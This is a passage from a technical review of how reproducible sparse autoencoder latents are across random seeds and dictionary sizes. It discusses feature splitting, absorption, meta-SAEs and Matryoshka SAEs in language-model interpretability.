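The same pair of SAEs can also get different scores depending on the measure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the average similarity between each latent and its best match in the other SAE, the fraction of latents for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count that requires the encoder and decoder to agree on the match. The average is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, which depends on the number of dimensions. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived this level from the statistics of random directions. In a small network with 128-dimensional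 activations, SAEs from different seeds averaged 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, reports an average of about 0.35 between seeds, which may be hardly better than chance if those networks are narrow.

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent. An earlier EleutherAI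 post reported 53 percent for two Pythia SAEs of the same size under the same rule, so the exact figure is less certain than the finding that a large share of latents had no counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of latents appeared in only one of the nine runs. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in any other run, independently of the rest, only about 1 percent (0.58^8) would be missing from all eight. So some latents must reappear reliably, while many hardly ever do. The share found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero.

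Many of the unmatched latents look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent from passages that activate it, then use the description to predict which of 200 other passages would also activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the average description scored 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a latent can have a good description without having a match in another SAE.

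The overlap fell as they added latents to the dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and it rose with longer training. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features a network uses. The results are good evidence that the list is incomplete, since a second run regularly found interpretable latents that the first had missed. They are weaker evidence that any particular latent isn't real, because an SAE with a limited number of latents may leave out a real feature, just as Barlow and Levick's recordings caught only three examples of a real type of cell.

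### Reappearance as a probability

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that nearly always reappears from one that happened to reappear once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They chose one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for a match to each of its latents. If X of them contained a match, the estimate of that latent's reappearance probability was

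p̂ = X / 95

With 95 comparisons, a latent whose true probability is 0.5 will usually get an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if its estimate is at most 0.05 (no more than four matches). They found that 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. The average probability was about 0.75, so the remaining 38 percent must have averaged roughly 0.6. A latent from that middle group would be missing from many dictionaries, even though it is clearly more than an accident of one run.

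As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then leveled off at about 8 percent. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents were also active less often than the stable ones, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average compared with 0.44 percent, and they often responded to the spelling of a word. One was active on words that start with "wr", whereas a typical stable latent was active on the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32 percent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

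### Why the figures differ

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on an even smaller Pythia model and found that 64 percent of latents were stable, a higher figure than in either of the other two studies. The three percentages measure different things, so the studies may disagree less than they seem to about how reproducible SAEs are.

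| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 Small | Pythia 70M |
| Location | Output of the sixth feedforward block | Residual stream, layer 7 | Residual stream, layer 3 |
| Dictionary size | 32,768 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Number of runs | 9 | 96 | 3 |
| What counts as a match | The same partner for encoder and decoder, with both similarities at least 0.7 | Any decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 | Any decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 |
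| Main result | 42% shared by two runs | 52% found in at least 95% of other runs | 64% found in both other runs |

Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent is best compared with Gerasimov and colleagues' average probability of 75 percent, because both are the chance that a latent has a match in one other run. The gap is therefore wider than it appears from the headline numbers. Lim and colleagues' definition of "stable" is much easier to meet than Gerasimov and colleagues'. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would appear in both of two other runs 64 percent of the time, but almost never in 91 of 95.

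The choice of network does not seem to explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 7 of Pythia 160M, and 57 percent of the latents were stable by their strict definition. The remaining possible explanations are the location within the network, the training settings and the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it also requires the encoder rows to match, but nobody has reported how much of the gap this explains.

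Results also vary within a single study. In Gerasimov and colleagues' survey of several networks, 45 percent of latents were stable and 8 percent unstable for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size as in their main experiment. In GPT-2 dictionaries of that size, the unstable share was 22 percent at layer 4 and 3 percent at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, it was 0.5 percent. In Lim and colleagues' study, raising the number of active latents from 64 to 256 reduced the stable share from 64 percent to 3 percent. Most latents at the higher setting never activated, and only about 16 percent of those that did were stable. Each of these percentages therefore describes a particular training setup, and there is no general rate at which SAE latents reappear.

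### Unstable latents and the subspaces they span

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by removing groups of latents from the SAE's code. They compared removing N stable latents with removing 4N unstable ones, because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token prediction when they put the altered reconstruction back into the model.

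This is good evidence that the stable latents carry most of what GPT-2 needs for ordinary text. It doesn't show that the unstable ones correspond to nothing, because average prediction error is a poor test of specialized features. A latent for words that begin with "wr" might matter a lot for a spelling task and almost nowhere else. A component's relevance depends on the behavior we want to explain, and this experiment tested only one very broad behavior.

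Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents have anything in common across runs. They measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions fills, using a quantity called effective rank:

ER = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the total spread that lies along the k-th main axis of the set, as measured by its singular values. A set of directions spread evenly over ten dimensions has an effective rank of 10, and the rank is lower if most of the spread lies along a few axes. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the unstable directions had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for sets of stable directions of the same size.

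Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the unstable directions in each SAE occupied a similar region. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main axes of the unstable directions in one SAE and found that they also captured most of the spread of the unstable directions in the others. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. Each training run probably finds a different set of directions that span the same subspace, as in the earlier example of two rotated pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data, though they say this explanation may not account for every unstable latent.

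For unstable latents, the subspace is more robust than any single direction. But its effective rank is 450, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59 percent of a typical direction's squared length, so some agreement is expected by chance. All 96 SAEs also learned from the same activations, so the recurring subspace may reflect the overall shape of those activations. Its recurrence is no evidence that GPT-2 uses it as a unit.

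If a region of activation space recurs, a new SAE might also place a direction within 46 degrees of a stable latent's direction without having learned the same feature. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched latents were active. The median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for its second-best match. So most stable latents respond to the same inputs across runs, and the lenient threshold is not producing the matches. Lim and colleagues note that this does not establish that the matched latents play the same causal role.

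Lim and colleagues also found that stability is fairly predictable from a single run. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82 percent of the time. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run should find an isolated direction, whereas latents in a crowded region have more freedom to rotate. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that take up many latents in every run.

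### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from stopping training too early. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error had stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the dictionaries from different seeds kept growing more alike for over a thousand passes. A researcher who stopped at the 20th pass would have concluded that the latents were nearly random. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can likewise appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5 percent of chance.

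High agreement between seeds can also be a temporary side effect of training. SAE designers sometimes reset latents that have stopped activating. In Liu's experiment, this briefly raised the average similarity to 0.888, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resets. Measuring at the peak would have made the dictionary seem more reproducible than it was.

In the limited-compute study, decoder directions became more similar across seeds with longer training, while agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind. Directions are the easiest to compare, so most published stability figures probably look somewhat better than figures based on effects would.

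### Why ReLU autoencoders agree more

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents. They included HierarchicalTopK, a variant that has to reconstruct the activation well at several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
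| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but their reconstructions were worse. With about the same number of active latents, the ReLU SAE left 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 percent for TopK. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain the greater stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents still had more stable latents than the TopK SAE with 32, even though their explained variance was nearly the same.

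Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK ones, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the reverse. They trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia 160M and measured the average similarity of latents paired by Hungarian matching. TopK SAEs were among the most consistent, at about 0.80. Standard ReLU SAEs scored lower, partly because they had many rarely active latents that matched badly. According to Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement. A latent that never activates has little chance to move away from its random starting direction, so a dictionary with many dead latents will score badly even if its active latents agree.

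If ReLU SAEs do agree more across seeds, the L1 penalty may be helping training find directions that the network uses, or it may be pushing every run toward the same wrong directions. The earlier example of the activation (1, 1) shows how the second could happen. The L1 penalty favors the diagonal latent even if later neurons read the two coordinates separately, so every run could learn that same latent and misrepresent the network.

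The lower explained variance is not conclusive either, because the L1 penalty shrinks activations, which would worsen the reconstruction even if every decoder direction were correct. The instability of TopK SAEs may likewise be due more to their training than to GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that a latent in a TopK SAE switches on and off abruptly, which may make it harder for training to reach a good minimum.

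Retraining can't distinguish between these explanations, because every new ReLU run has the same penalty. The stable share of TopK latents collapses when Gerasimov and colleagues replace GPT-2 with a random network, which is some evidence that stability doesn't come from the objective alone. But this shows only that stable latents depend on some structure in a trained network's activations, and the latents may still divide that structure differently than the network does.

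### The case for consistency

In an earlier version of *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urged the field to treat agreement between runs as a standard requirement. Their reasons were practical: if every run produces a new dictionary, other researchers cannot replicate a finding about a particular latent, and somebody has to interpret thousands of latents again after each retraining. Common techniques such as steering a model with a latent, or removing one to erase a bias, also assume that the latent is more definite than the outcome of one run.

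They argued that even if SAE features are merely a useful decomposition, the decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. Some worried that a focus on stability would discourage exploration. They agreed that single runs are valuable for exploring, but argued that claims about causes or safety need a higher standard. They also showed that high agreement is attainable and that latents that agree more closely have more similar meanings. When an automated system described both latents in a pair, a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions 8.3 out of 10 if the latents' directions were close, and 1.7 if they were nearly perpendicular.

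Song and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 version about what consistency can establish. They write that consistency is "not a substitute for faithfulness", meaning that a dictionary may be perfectly reproducible and still misrepresent the network.

### Methods that raise agreement

Researchers have developed several ways to make SAEs agree more. The most direct is to train two SAEs side by side and penalize differences between them, as Marks and others did in 2024. Agreement between these SAEs can't count as independent support for the latents they share, because they were trained to agree.

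Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and others introduced in 2025, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of representative data points, with at most a small deviation. The representative points come from a clustering algorithm. Fel and others reported that this constraint made the dictionaries more stable, but Brzozowski and Chung found that the stability came from the starting dictionary. All the archetypal SAEs had started with the same one, so they agreed perfectly before training began.

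Brzozowski and Chung tested the effects of the archetypal constraint and the starting point separately on Pythia 160M. When they gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, the average distance between dictionaries (1 minus the best cosine similarity) fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint seemed to slow convergence. When they gave ordinary SAEs the same clustered starting point, the final dictionaries were more alike than those of the archetypal SAEs. These experiments covered one layer of one language model and a single class of images, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

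They draw a useful distinction between stability, which is agreement at the end of training, and stabilization, in which runs start far apart and move together. Only stabilization suggests that the data are leading the runs to a common answer. But stabilization can also occur without revealing anything about the network. If a designer picked an arbitrary dictionary and penalized differences from it, runs with different seeds would start far apart and converge on that dictionary.

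Other methods remove degrees of freedom that have no obvious value. *Aligned Training*, a second paper by Brzozowski and Chung (2026), requires the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal one, because this would have to hold for a latent that perfectly reconstructed an activation alone and without offsets. The requirement made dictionaries from different seeds more similar, nearly eliminated dead latents and improved reconstruction. Greater stability therefore doesn't have to mean worse reconstruction, although the comparison between ReLU and TopK might suggest that it does.

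*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ordered SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first latent alone, from the first two, from the first three, and so on. This pushes early latents to represent whatever matters most for reconstruction. Fixing the order would do little for stability by itself, since the Hungarian algorithm already ignores order when matching latents across seeds, but the extra reconstruction requirements also limit which directions the early latents can take. On Gemma-2 2B, the early latents were more stable than those of a similar design that orders latents only in groups. Somewhere after the first thousand latents, the ordered SAEs became less stable than the other design, and their average stability over the whole dictionary was lower.

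Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Automatic descriptions fitted its latents slightly better, but it was slightly worse at isolating concepts for removal. Some of the selected latents also became less reproducible during the additional training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

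A pooled dictionary is a sensible tool, but Gerasimov and colleagues selected its latents because they reappeared across runs, so its stability is not new evidence that they are real. The evidence is how often latents reappeared in the original runs, which nobody had adjusted to agree. For the other methods, the evidence is any agreement beyond what the constraint would produce on any data. Aligned training and ordered SAEs may well show such agreement, but a higher stability score alone doesn't establish that they do.

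### What a new seed tests

Retraining an SAE tests reliability in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because almost everything except the starting weights stays the same. In most of these studies, both SAEs even see the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes latents easier to match, and that nobody knows whether the latents would still be stable if the order changed.

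More runs give a more precise estimate of how often a latent reappears, but they do not keep adding evidence that it is real, because even 96 runs would all share any error that comes from the sparsity objective. Retraining is therefore a weak form of multiple determination. It rules out the explanation that the latent came from a particular set of starting weights, but it does not rule out other rival explanations.

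Disagreement between runs can be more informative than agreement. If SAEs with equally good reconstructions contain different latents, then the data and the objective have not determined a single dictionary in practice, and no one run can be treated as the network's true list of parts. It is much harder to conclude anything about an individual latent that fails to reappear. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96 between runs, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. They warn that features for languages with little training text, or for uncommon behaviors, may look inconsistent because they are rarely active. Keeping only the stable latents could therefore discard the features needed to investigate rare behavior.

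## Changing the size of the dictionary

The seed studies compared SAEs with the same number of latents. Researchers choose that number, and nothing in the network under study determines it. If latents correspond to parts of the network, changing the dictionary size should either leave them unchanged or change them in ways that make sense for real parts.

### From one base64 latent to three

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, one latent responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another mainly to digits. The third had no obvious pattern,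 but when Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it most, they found readable text.

This was the first well-known case of feature splitting, and the narrower latents differed in their effects as well as their triggers. The digit latent raised the probability of further digits much less than the letter latent did. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two adjacent digits would normally form a single token, so one digit token seldom follows another. They saw similar differences in technical prose. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical text, which favored general continuations such as "denominator". In the largest dictionary, a latent for machine learning text favored "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra favored "quotient" and "subgroup". At least some of the narrow latents therefore follow distinctions that affect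 the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would represent each cluster with one broad latent, so a poor choice of dictionary size would lose only detail. But they also noticed that latents at one size could merge as well as split to form the latents at the next. This pattern, which they called "more complex than a tree", fits the conjecture less well.

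### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units. A set of canonical units is unique, complete (it leaves out no feature that we need) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Letters come close to being canonical units of written English, but syllables do not, because they break down into letters. The disagreement between seeds already counts against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues developed one method to test completeness and another to test atomicity.

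SAE stitching tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the effect on the reconstruction. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the small SAE has only the direction (1, 0), so it outputs (1, 0) with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent for (0, 1) from the larger SAE reduces the error to 0. Adding the larger SAE's own version of (1, 0) instead makes the output (2, 0) and doubles the error to 2, because both latents reconstruct the same component of the activation.

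Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent, and link it to every latent in the smaller SAE that passes the threshold. The links sort the latents of both SAEs into groups.
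4. In each group, remove the smaller SAE's latents and put the larger SAE's latents in their place.

These steps turn the smaller SAE into the larger one. When Leask and colleagues applied stitching to their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, adding novel latents improved reconstruction on average but increased the number of active latents. Swapping the reconstruction latents almost always reduced that number, because the larger SAE encodes the same information more sparsely.

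Going from 768 to 1,536 latents, they found that 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43 percent) were novel. Adding all of them cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent. The latent for "make sure" was one of them, and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated it, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Retraining alone could hardly produce so many novel latents, because 94 percent of latents had a counterpart when the two SAEs were the same size. (That is more than most of the seed studies found, perhaps because these SAEs used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK.)

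The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. The larger ones probably are too, since Leask and colleagues also found novel latents each time they doubled the size further. But stitching measures only what is missing from the reconstruction and cannot establish that GPT-2 uses a novel latent as a unit. The threshold is also a rule of thumb, and a value of 0.4 separated the two groups better for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

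### Six latents or nine

Larger SAEs also had latents that closely matched several latents in a smaller SAE. This should be rare if a bigger dictionary only added detail. Leask and colleagues explain it with their example of colors and shapes, in which nine combined latents such as "blue square" can replace six basic ones. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length one, a blue square has the activation (1, 1) and the combined latent points along the diagonal. Using this latent in place of the two basic ones lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

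An SAE with only six latents still does best with the basic ones, unless the penalty is so strong that ignoring some of the objects lowers the loss. The incentive to combine attributes grows with their number. With three attributes of ten values each, the SAE could use 30 basic latents with three active at a time, or 1,000 combined latents with one active at a time.

The example also shows a weakness in stitching. "Blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", so it barely passes the threshold and counts as a reconstruction latent with two counterparts. A latent that combines three perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.577 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. Some novel latents may be combinations of this kind, but most can't be, since adding latents below the threshold tended to improve the reconstruction.

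One response is to change what the SAE minimizes. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes using description length, the number of bits needed to record the code, to decide when a split is worth having. Suppose features A and B are each present 10 percent of the time. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three mutually exclusive latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent code has fewer active latents on average. But suppose we record each latent's on or off state separately, using as few bits as possible. If A and B are independent, the two-latent code takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-latent code takes 0.954, so the split isn't worth having. If A and B occur together 8 percent of the time, the two-latent code still takes 0.938 bits, but the three-latent code takes only 0.685. This rule avoids splits for combinations that happen only by chance, but frequent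 co-occurrence in the data doesn't prove that the network treats a combination as a unit.

### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested atomicity by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from an average of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents, and it explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would explain only about 5 percent.

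Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73 percent of the time on a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

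The meta-latents also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed almost as well. The directions of the broad latents therefore remain in a large dictionary as components that many narrow latents share.

It is less clear whether the Einstein latent is merely a bundle of these ingredients. Bricken and colleagues suggested that similar features have similar directions because they should have similar effects on the model's output. GPT-2 could therefore have a separate Einstein feature that points partly along the "scientist" direction because both make words about science more likely. The evidence for that feature would then be in the part of the latent that the other ingredients can't explain. The meta-SAE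 leaves 45 percent of the variance unexplained, which could come from such features or from its own imprecision. The meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so it is not a very independent check on the first SAE.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) turns the meta-SAE test into a training method. It trains an SAE with 20,480 latents together with a meta-SAE of 1,800, and penalizes the main SAE for any latent that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. This pushes the dictionary toward latents that are hard to decompose. A good score on the test would then be weak evidence about the network, because the SAE was trained to achieve it.

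### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also cause a general latent that appears intact to miss some of the cases it should activate on, because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption* and called it feature absorption.

They first produced it in artificial data with four features, each with its own perpendicular direction. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Chanin and colleagues then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did, as "short" occurs only when "starts with S" does. This gave two distorted latents:

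| | When it activates | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | Feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | Feature 0 |
| Specific latent | Feature 1 is present | Feature 0 plus feature 1 |

The general latent has the right direction but activates on the wrong inputs, while the specific latent activates on the right inputs but has the wrong direction. The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement because the SAE can represent an input containing both features with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

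They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the model's knowledge of which letter a word starts with. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labeled examples to detect a property in the activations. One SAE had a latent that seemed to track words starting with S cleanly, but it did not activate on "short", and a latent for "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's direction aligned only about a fifth as much with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

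Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before zeroing it, the effect disappeared. The network therefore represents the first letter of "short" in the usual direction, and only the SAE's description of the network has a gap. Someone who read only the inputs that activate the main latent would probably miss this gap.

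Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports an average rate of up to about 0.35 across a broad set of dictionaries and notes that the detailed intervention covers only one latent in one dictionary. The true rate may be higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent activates only weakly.

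Shrinking the dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because the survey finds that it worsens hedging, in which one latent merges several features. Absorption is caused by the sparsity term, but hedging comes from the reconstruction term, since an SAE with too few latents reconstructs better when each one covers more. *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for networks that analyze medical images. Its smallest SAEs had broad, unclear latents, while its largest split features into fragments and left many latents dead, so it used the middle size. That is a sensible choice for practical use, but it doesn't show how many features the network has.

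### Does splitting ever stop?

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) concludes that as the dictionary of an idealized SAE with an L1 penalty grows, its latents keep splitting until each activation has its own, except that activations on the same ray from a central point can share one. This happens because whenever two latents with different directions combine to reconstruct an activation, a single latent pointing straight at it would lower the penalty, as the diagonal latent did for (1, 1).

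Bricken and colleagues were right that an unlimited dictionary would have an ideal solution, but in Dorrell's setting that solution is more like a catalog of the training data than a list of the network's features. Although dictionaries of realistic size are far from this limit, the result removes the reason to assume that a larger dictionary represents the network's features more accurately.

Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary of any size cannot contain a latent that activates only when another latent with a different direction is active. For example, "Labrador" and "dog" cannot both appear if every labrador also activates "dog". The SAE can resolve this by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed (splitting) or by restricting "dog" to the remaining breeds (absorption). In an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, none of 14 million pairs of latents violated this rule on text like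 the training data. The absence of such pairs from a standard dictionary is therefore not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies. The proof applies to an ideal solution without the limits of a real encoder, so practical SAEs may violate the rule.

A strong enough sparsity penalty can stop the number of features from growing with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this growth to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. It tests SAEs on a network with 64 hidden neurons that learned three simple logical tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. With an L1 strength of 0.1 or more, the number of features leveled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons. At 0.01 it kept rising, and at 10 the features disappeared. The result is encouraging, but a stable count doesn't guarantee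 that the features are the right ones, and nobody knows the correct penalty for a large language model in advance.

Under some conditions it is cheaper to merge features than to split them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as "fruit", whose members (apple, banana, pear) share a direction v. Each member i also has a direction rᵢ of its own, with strength α. If k members are present at once, the activation is

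x = k v + α Σ rᵢ

Suppose that the penalty counts active latents. Giving each member a latent reconstructs x exactly and costs λk. Using a single latent for the family costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when

λ ≥ α² k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five, so the training objective favors merging more strongly when features often appear together. If members never appear together, k is 1 and no penalty gives the family latent a lower loss. The formula compares only these two options, and a trained SAE may mix them. Even so, the formula shows that the penalty and the text's statistics can determine whether a dictionary contains "fruit" or "apple", without any change in how the network represents either.

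### Autoencoders that keep general latents

Several newer designs try to keep broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced the best known, the Matryoshka SAE, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents and is trained to reconstruct the activation from the first 2,048 alone, from the first 6,144, and so on through five nested dictionaries. The loss adds up the errors of all five.

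This discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later, so the smallest dictionary cannot use the "short" latent. If "starts with S" failed to activate on "short", that dictionary would not capture the word's first letter, and its error would rise. Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The first three rows below are for SAEs with an average of 40 active latents, and the last is for a separate pair of somewhat smaller SAEs.

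| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to identify a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Variance in decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains | 55% | 42% |

They also trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-word latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that still activated on "Lily".

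Absorption is therefore not inevitable in large dictionaries, and reducing it takes only about 50 percent more training time and makes reconstruction slightly worse. The low absorption rate is fairly good evidence that the general latents match something in the network, because the probes learned the first letters from labels and not from an SAE. But the advantage may not extend to every kind of feature. On networks trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which facts about the board to look for, Matryoshka SAEs recovered those facts about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and somewhat worse when many were.

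Other designs arrange the hierarchy differently. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) assign each narrow latent to a broader parent and let it activate only when the parent does. In their comparison on GPT-2, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but did worse than TopK on both problems. A design meant to capture hierarchy can therefore still split features, and good reconstruction doesn't show whether it does.

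### Artifacts, or genus and species?

The boundaries of latents change with the size of the dictionary, which may mean that latents are artifacts. Biologists came to doubt the mesosome partly because its size changed with the preparation method. Alternatively, a broad latent and the narrower latents that replace it in a larger dictionary may be equally real and differ only in generality, like a genus and its species.

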